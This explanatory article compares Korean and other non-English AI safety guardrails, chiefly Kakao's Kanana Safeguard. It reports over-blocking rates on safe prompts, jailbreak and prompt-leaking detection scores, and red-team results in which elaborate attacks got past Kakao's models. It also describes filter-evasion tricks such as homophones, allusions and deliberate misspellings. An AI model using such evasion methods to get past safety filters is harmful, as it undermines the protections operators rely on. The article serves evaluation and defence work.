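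Mozilla.ai's 2026 measurements are also in English, but they are valuable because Mozilla.ai has no competing guardrail model. The scores were 0.86 on WildGuardMix, 0.80 on Aegis, 0.77 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.73 on JBB, all sets of harmful and harmless text. The documentation page *Kanana Safeguard* doesn't say which of Kakao's models produced each score, but the harm model is the default in the software it documents.

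The false positive rates were much worse. The rate was 49% on XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous (one asks how to kill a computer process), and 59% on OR-Bench, a larger collection built on the same idea.

Samsung's XSTest score is consistent with this. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a rate of 49% means about 123 false alarms. To reach an F1 of 0.74 with that many false alarms, the harm model must have caught about 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts: 2 × 190 / (2 × 190 + 123 + 10) = 0.74. Results from two separate testers thus suggest that the model catches nearly all the unsafe prompts on this set and flags half of the safe ones, much as it did on Kor Ethical QA.

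It is hard to tell how well the English rates predict Korean ones. XSTest relies on English double meanings that a Korean model may not have learned, and the model should misread Korean idioms less often. But KT and MarkrAI found over-blocking in Korean too, so unfamiliar English can't be the only cause. The model also gets the prompts without replies, so Kakao's training on safe replies can't help here.

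### Prompt attacks

Samsung's paper also gives the scores for the Prompt model that are missing from Kakao's chapter. The tests cover jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a chatbot break its safety rules. Samsung used two public English sets (StrongREJECT and Detect-Jailbreak), a private set of its own, and Korean counterparts of all three.

| Test set | Language | F1 | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
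|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Korean | 0.59 | 49% | 18% |
| Detect-Jailbreak | Korean | 0.77 | 8% | 48% |
| Samsung's private set | Korean | 0.52 | 62% | 19% |
| Average | Korean | 0.63 | 40% | 28% |
| StrongREJECT | English | 0.63 | 50% | 8% |
| Detect-Jailbreak | English | 0.80 | 8% | 38% |
| Samsung's private set | English | 0.59 | 57% | 9% |
| Average | English | 0.67 | 38% | 18% |

Kakao tuned the Prompt model to favor precision, but it still raised many false alarms and missed many attacks. On Detect-Jailbreak, the balance between these errors was the reverse of what Kakao intended. Samsung also ran the model on clearly harmless text from sources such as MMLU and KMMLU, two collections of exam questions, and it flagged only 5% in Korean and 1% in English. Kakao's tuning seems to protect people who ask ordinary questions from false alarms, but it does less for people whose harmless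 prompts resemble attacks, such as long role-play instructions.

The English average supports Kakao's claim to match foreign products, since Amazon's guardrail service scored 0.65 and Microsoft's 0.58. In Korean, the two services scored 0.64 and 0.49. Microsoft's service missed far more attacks than Kakao's model but flagged only 6% of harmless Korean prompts, so an operator who puts precision first might prefer it.

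Samsung's own attack filter averaged 0.86 in Korean and 0.85 in English. The comparison isn't neutral, because Lee and colleagues at Samsung list the publisher of Detect-Jailbreak among the sources of their training data. Even so, the Prompt model narrowly beat Samsung's filter on the English version of Detect-Jailbreak, 0.80 to 0.77. Samsung's tests also have no separate score for prompt leaking, the type of attack for which Kakao had to write its own examples, so they don't measure how well those examples worked.

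Mozilla.ai's page also includes results for prompt attacks, but its software supports only the harm model and Siren, so the results don't cover the Prompt model. They do show roughly how much protection an operator has without it. Kakao's default model caught 35% of the attacks in Gandalf, a set of attempts to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password, and scored an F1 of 0.41 on another set of injected instructions. This fits the expectation that the harm model provides poor protection against prompt leaking.

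Samsung tested all three Kakao models together in a Korean red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They stopped most of the simpler attacks but almost none of the most elaborate ones. Samsung's content filter alone did no better against the elaborate attacks, but combined with Samsung's attack filter, it stopped nearly all of them. Samsung designed both the attacks and the filter, which probably inflates its own result. Even so, the elaborate attacks are still a problem for an operator who relies on Kakao's three models.

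## How does it compare with other guardrails for Korean and other non-English languages?

Most labelled examples of harmful text are in English, so developers of Korean guardrails must make up for the missing Korean data. Kakao produced most of its data in Korean, which is slow and takes specialists. Other developers have looked for methods that take less work. Samsung SDS translates English data and repairs the translations, KT transfers an English guardrail's training to a Korean model by arithmetic, and Alibaba and NVIDIA each offer one model for many languages.

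### Translating English data and repairing it

Samsung's guardrail, SGuard-v1, started from two public English datasets, WildGuardMix (86,759 examples) and Aegis (30,007). Translating them into Korean damaged some of the text. Lee and colleagues at Samsung attribute this to safety training, which often makes translators built on language models refuse to produce harmful text. The translation may then mean something different or even the opposite. In their example, "How can I make someone feel insecure?" was first translated into Korean as a question about how to keep the other person from feeling insecure.

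To catch such reversals, Samsung gave the English and Korean texts to a second language model with 70 billion parameters and told it to compare their meanings and rewrite the Korean if they differed. In the example, the rewrite removes the negation, which restores the question of how to make somebody feel insecure.

Kakao had a similar problem with its attack data and retranslated or deleted the prompts that translation had changed. Samsung's method saves examples that Kakao would have deleted, probably including some subtle ones. It depends on the second model detecting the change, though, and Lee and colleagues at Samsung don't measure how much the repairs improved the finished guardrail. Even perfect translation only reproduces the questions English speakers ask, so a translated American dataset won't include one about disinfecting a cut with soju.

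Samsung created more examples by blending harmless and harmful text. In one case, it combined a question about whether rusty disc brakes make a mountain bike unsafe with a message thanking a chatbot for a self-harm method. The resulting text asks whether a broken brake cable could be used to hurt people. Such examples make it harder for the model to assume a message is safe because its subject is ordinary.

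For its attack filter, Samsung combined 60 attack techniques with ten harmful requests each, then translated and repaired the 600 results. It also made versions without the harmful requests and labelled them safe. Kakao's Prompt model is meant to flag those too, so the two companies define an attack differently. If Samsung's test sets follow its own definition, some of the false alarms in its test of the Prompt model come from this difference rather than from model errors.

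SGuard-v1 is also much smaller. Its two filters have 2 billion parameters each, and Samsung measured 6,357 MB of graphics memory for the content filter, compared with 16,353 MB for Kakao's harm model. Siren is the same size as the harm model, so an operator who keeps both loaded probably needs about 33 GB before adding the Prompt model. Samsung's two filters should fit in about 13 GB. Unlike Kakao's models, Samsung's content filter also gives a separate verdict and confidence score for each of its five categories.

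### Adding a guardrail's training to a Korean model

KT's method, Guard Vector, needs no new training at first. It uses three models with the same architecture: Llama 3.1, which is Meta's general language model; Llama Guard 3, which Meta made by training Llama 3.1 to classify harmful text; and a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on Korean. For the Korean model, KT used one from the Korean game company NCSoft.

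Lee and colleagues at KT subtract the parameters of the base model from those of the guardrail, one by one, and add the difference to the Korean model:

Guard Vector = Llama Guard 3 − Llama 3.1

Korean guardrail = Korean Llama + Guard Vector

Suppose one parameter is 0.20 in Llama 3.1 and 0.26 in Llama Guard 3, so safety training raised it by 0.06. If the same parameter is 0.23 in the Korean model, adding 0.06 gives the new guardrail a value of 0.29. The difference is meant to capture what Meta's model learned about harm, more or less independently of language, while the Korean model supplies the knowledge of Korean. KT doesn't change the Korean model's parameters that turn tokens into numbers, turn numbers back into tokens, or keep the values inside the network in a steady range.

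On KT's own set of Korean replies, this raised F1 from 82.05 to 91.62 without a single labelled Korean example. KT repeated the experiment with other models and languages:

| Starting guardrail | Language model it was added to | Test set | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | NCSoft's Korean Llama | KT's own set | 82.05 | 91.62 |
| Llama Guard 3 | NCSoft's Korean Llama | Kor Ethical QA | 83.29 | 94.80 |
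| Llama Guard 3 | Another Korean Llama | Kor Ethical QA | 83.29 | 87.38 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Chinese Llama | ChineseSafe | 43.52 | 48.14 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Japanese Llama | LLM-jp Toxicity | 73.40 | 80.66 |
| ShieldGemma | Korean Gemma | KT's own set | 63.79 | 74.39 |
| ShieldGemma | Korean Gemma | Korean WildGuardMix | 35.07 | 45.36 |

Every score rose, which is impressive for a method that only uses subtraction and addition, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the language model. On Kor Ethical QA, NCSoft's model gained 11.5 points and the other Korean Llama only 4.1. The method also can't make a weak guardrail good, and the F1 of 48 in Chinese is still poor. False alarms rose slightly on KT's 108 harmless replies that contain alarming words, with the share that passed falling from 99.1% to 95.4%.

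The resulting model used no Korean training data for the classification task, yet it came within two points of Kakao's harm model on KT's set and was well ahead on Kor Ethical QA. It must have cost far less than producing Kakao's data. But a developer can only use this method if somebody has already published both a guardrail and a Korean model from the same base. The model's judgement of what is harmful also comes from Meta, so there is no reason to expect it to cover something like the Juvenile Protection Act.

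KT then trained the combined model on labelled Korean replies, including partial ones, and its F1 on KT's set reached 98.38. Llama Guard 3 reached 96.31 with the same training but no added vector. Adding the vector therefore matters less once a developer has Korean data, although it still cut the average of the two error rates from 3.58% to 1.61%.

The trained version answers with one token, as Kakao's models do, which makes it faster. In KT's tests, it handled about 50% more checks per second than Llama Guard 3 with 200 requests running at once, and twice as many with ten. KT also compares the probabilities of the model's "safe" and "unsafe" tokens, which gives operators a threshold to adjust.

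### One model for many languages

Qwen3Guard is part of the Qwen model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. It classifies prompts and replies and grades their level of risk. Qwen (2025) reports strong results in English, Chinese and "multilingual environments", but a score pooled over many languages doesn't show how well the model does in Korean. Samsung tested it only in English, and neither KT's Korean comparison nor MarkrAI's includes it.

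NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard doesn't list Korean as a supported language. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) lists nine languages, including Japanese, Mandarin and Thai. NVIDIA trained the model on English examples, translations of them and synthetic text. It may still catch a good deal of unsafe Korean text, but an operator who relied on it for Korean would be using it outside its stated coverage.

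NVIDIA's model takes its list of forbidden categories from the operator's instruction, so the operator can add new ones, such as requests about gambling by minors. Kakao's taxonomy is fixed unless a developer retrains the model. NVIDIA does not warn of any particular loss of accuracy on new categories, but those are the ones an operator would most need to test.

### Guardrails for one country

Building a guardrail for Singapore is harder than building one for Korea in one respect, because Singaporeans mix languages within a sentence. Singlish, the local form of English, includes Chinese and Malay words as well as its own slang and abbreviations. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua et al., 2025) describes a guardrail that Singapore's government technology agency built for this kind of text and now uses across government services.

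Kakao's models run entirely on the operator's own machines, while LionGuard 2 depends on an OpenAI model to convert each message into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A much smaller model then classifies the message from those numbers. This classifier has only 0.85 million parameters, and LionGuard 2's developers can retrain it in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. But they may have to retrain and retest it whenever OpenAI changes the larger model.

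Tan and colleagues trained the same design on different data. Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, public English datasets alone gave 45.3, and the two together gave 81.5. This is good evidence for Kakao's decision to make its own data, though perhaps not as strong as the gap suggests. Tan and colleagues' final training set has over five times as many local comments as public English texts. If the comparison used a similar ratio, quantity explains part of the difference.

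Tan and colleagues also had a language model translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, but they removed the translations because they lowered the scores. After reading some, the team suspected that the translator had lost the toxicity or missed the context. Kakao and Samsung in South Korea also found that translation degrades harmful text. Kakao deleted or retranslated the faulty text, Samsung repaired it, and the Singapore team stopped using translation.

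Deliberate misspelling is another shared problem. Tan and colleagues added random typing errors to a Singlish test set, and LionGuard 2's F1 fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2. Chinese users can also disguise words in other ways, for example by using characters that sound the same or alluding to a story that readers will recognise. In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese guardrail to handle these tricks. They turned 46,742 real user prompts from Chinese institutions into 109,312 rewritten ones with homophones, allusions, irony and requests hidden inside other requests.

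They then trained two models against each other. A generator rewrites prompts, a classifier judges them, and the generator learns to write more like those the classifier got wrong. Kakao added noise to its training text for a similar purpose, but altered spelling is a narrower kind of disguise than allusion. CHILLGuard reached an F1 of 89.77 on its own test set. Yu and colleagues report that this is 15.92% above the best competitor, a strict version of Qwen3Guard, which therefore scored about 77. The gap is large given that Qwen3Guard comes from a Chinese company, although the test set was produced by the same process as CHILLGuard's training data.

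CHILLGuard's taxonomy depends on local law even more than Kakao's does. Yu and colleagues based its 31 categories on Chinese regulations, and one of the five main groups is "Violations of Core Socialist Values". Adapting a guardrail to a country can mean enforcing that country's limits on political speech. Kakao based only one category on a specific Korean law, and that category, adult-only matters, is mild by comparison.

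### Drug gimbap and killer smiles

A guardrail that reacts to the Korean words for drugs and murder will block harmless messages, such as a request for a restaurant that serves "drug gimbap" (마약김밥). The name means that the gimbap, a roll of rice and seaweed, is addictively good. Similarly, a "killer smile" (살인미소) is a charming smile.

MarkrAI built K-SafeGuard to avoid this. The hosting page *MarkrAI/ksafeguard-8b* (2026) dates its publication to 3 July 2026. MarkrAI started from Kanana 1.5, a Kakao language model with 8 billion parameters, so both guardrails are built on Kakao's technology. K-SafeGuard takes a user's message and the chatbot's reply, and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the reply is harmful. Operators can use the refusal verdicts to see whether the chatbot itself refuses too many harmless requests. However, K-SafeGuard gives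 no risk category, and it generates a few words per verdict, while Kakao's model generates one token.

MarkrAI also made K-OverRefusal, a benchmark for over-blocking in Korean. The table shows results on this benchmark and on a Korean translation of WildGuardMix's prompts. WildGuard is an English guardrail, and WildGuard-ko is a smaller Korean counterpart.

| Guardrail | F1 on K-OverRefusal | F1 on translated prompts |
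|---|---|---|
| K-SafeGuard | 0.917 | 0.954 |
| Kakao's harm model | 0.745 | 0.804 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.742 | 0.767 |
| WildGuard-ko | 0.736 | 0.939 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.655 | 0.582 |
| WildGuard | 0.597 | 0.821 |

K-SafeGuard wrongly flagged 12.4% of the safe prompts in K-OverRefusal. The next lowest rate was WildGuard's, at 31.4%, but WildGuard still got the worst F1, presumably because it missed many harmful prompts, which F1 also penalizes. MarkrAI doesn't list Kakao's rate.

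The harm model's score is almost the same as Llama Guard 3's, even though Kakao built its models because foreign guardrails missed Korean metaphors and slang. The result also fits poorly with MarkrAI's explanation that Korean guardrails block idioms because their developers trained them on translated English. WildGuard-ko fits that explanation well, with an excellent score on translated prompts and a mediocre one on K-OverRefusal. But Kakao made most of its data in Korean, and its model did no better. Native data probably helps with idioms only if it includes many harmless sentences with frightening words, and Kakao mentions none for the harm model.

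MarkrAI created the benchmark and trained the model that scored highest on it, so that model's 0.17 lead may shrink on an independent benchmark. The near-tie between Kakao's and Meta's models is more trustworthy, since MarkrAI had no obvious reason to favour either.

### Was Kakao the first Korean company?

The Korean company Naver, Kakao's main rival, developed a small safety model before Kakao did. *SLM as Guardian* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) presented it at a conference in November 2024. Naver's model both detects harmful queries and writes the safe replies, while Kakao's models only do the detection.

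Kakao's claim, however, is about publishing models. The headline of its press release calls Kanana Safeguard the "First Open-Source Release by a Korean Company", while the text describes Kakao as the first Korean company to release three models as open source. Read literally, the text makes a narrower claim, which would hold even if another Korean company had already released one model. Kwon and colleagues' abstract doesn't mention releasing their model's weights. Unless Naver released them separately, its paper shows that Kakao came to the research later but doesn't disprove the claim about open release.

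### What became of Kanana Safeguard

The models quickly became a standard baseline. KT and Samsung both tested against them within six months of the release, and MarkrAI did so in 2026. This is partly because developers who want to show progress in Korean need a Korean model to outperform, and few others were available to download.

Mozilla.ai added two of the three models, the harm model and Siren, to its any-guardrail software. According to *Kanana Safeguard*, the software treats a message as unsafe if it can't find a valid verdict in the models' output. This is cautious, but a technical fault then looks like a blocked message unless the developer checks for it.

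Kakao (2026) says that Kanana Safeguard already runs across its key AI services. Kakao's agreement with kt cloud has three stages: putting the models on kt cloud's platform, refining them on customers' real cases, and jointly building a platform to manage safety tools. Kt cloud belongs to the KT group, whose guardrail had beaten Kakao's in KT's tests, so accuracy on those tests evidently didn't decide the choice. The second stage could improve quality the most, because it would bring in traffic from outside Kakao.

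Kakao promised consistent updates at the launch, but it does not appear to have released a newer open version of any of the three models since May 2025. It may well have improved the copies it runs itself, but those improvements wouldn't reach developers who downloaded the originals. The plans 박 reported in October 2026 concern software agents instead.

Kakao also helped build AssurAI, a public-sector benchmark developed in November 2025 with the Telecommunications Technology Association and the university KAIST for a project of South Korea's science ministry. It has 9,560 items in 35 risk categories, designed for Korean society and culture, and covers text, images and audio. Kakao used it in August 2026 to test two of its own small chatbot models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*. With a language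 model as the judge, both scored 0.70, ahead of similar-sized models from Google (0.68 and 0.66) and Alibaba (0.58 and 0.62).

Those scores measure how safely the chatbots answer, not how well a guardrail detects unsafe answers. AssurAI could still help test guardrails if people labelled chatbots' replies to its prompts as safe or unsafe. They could then compare Kanana Safeguard with its rivals on the same Korean test, using material that no guardrail developer had written alone.
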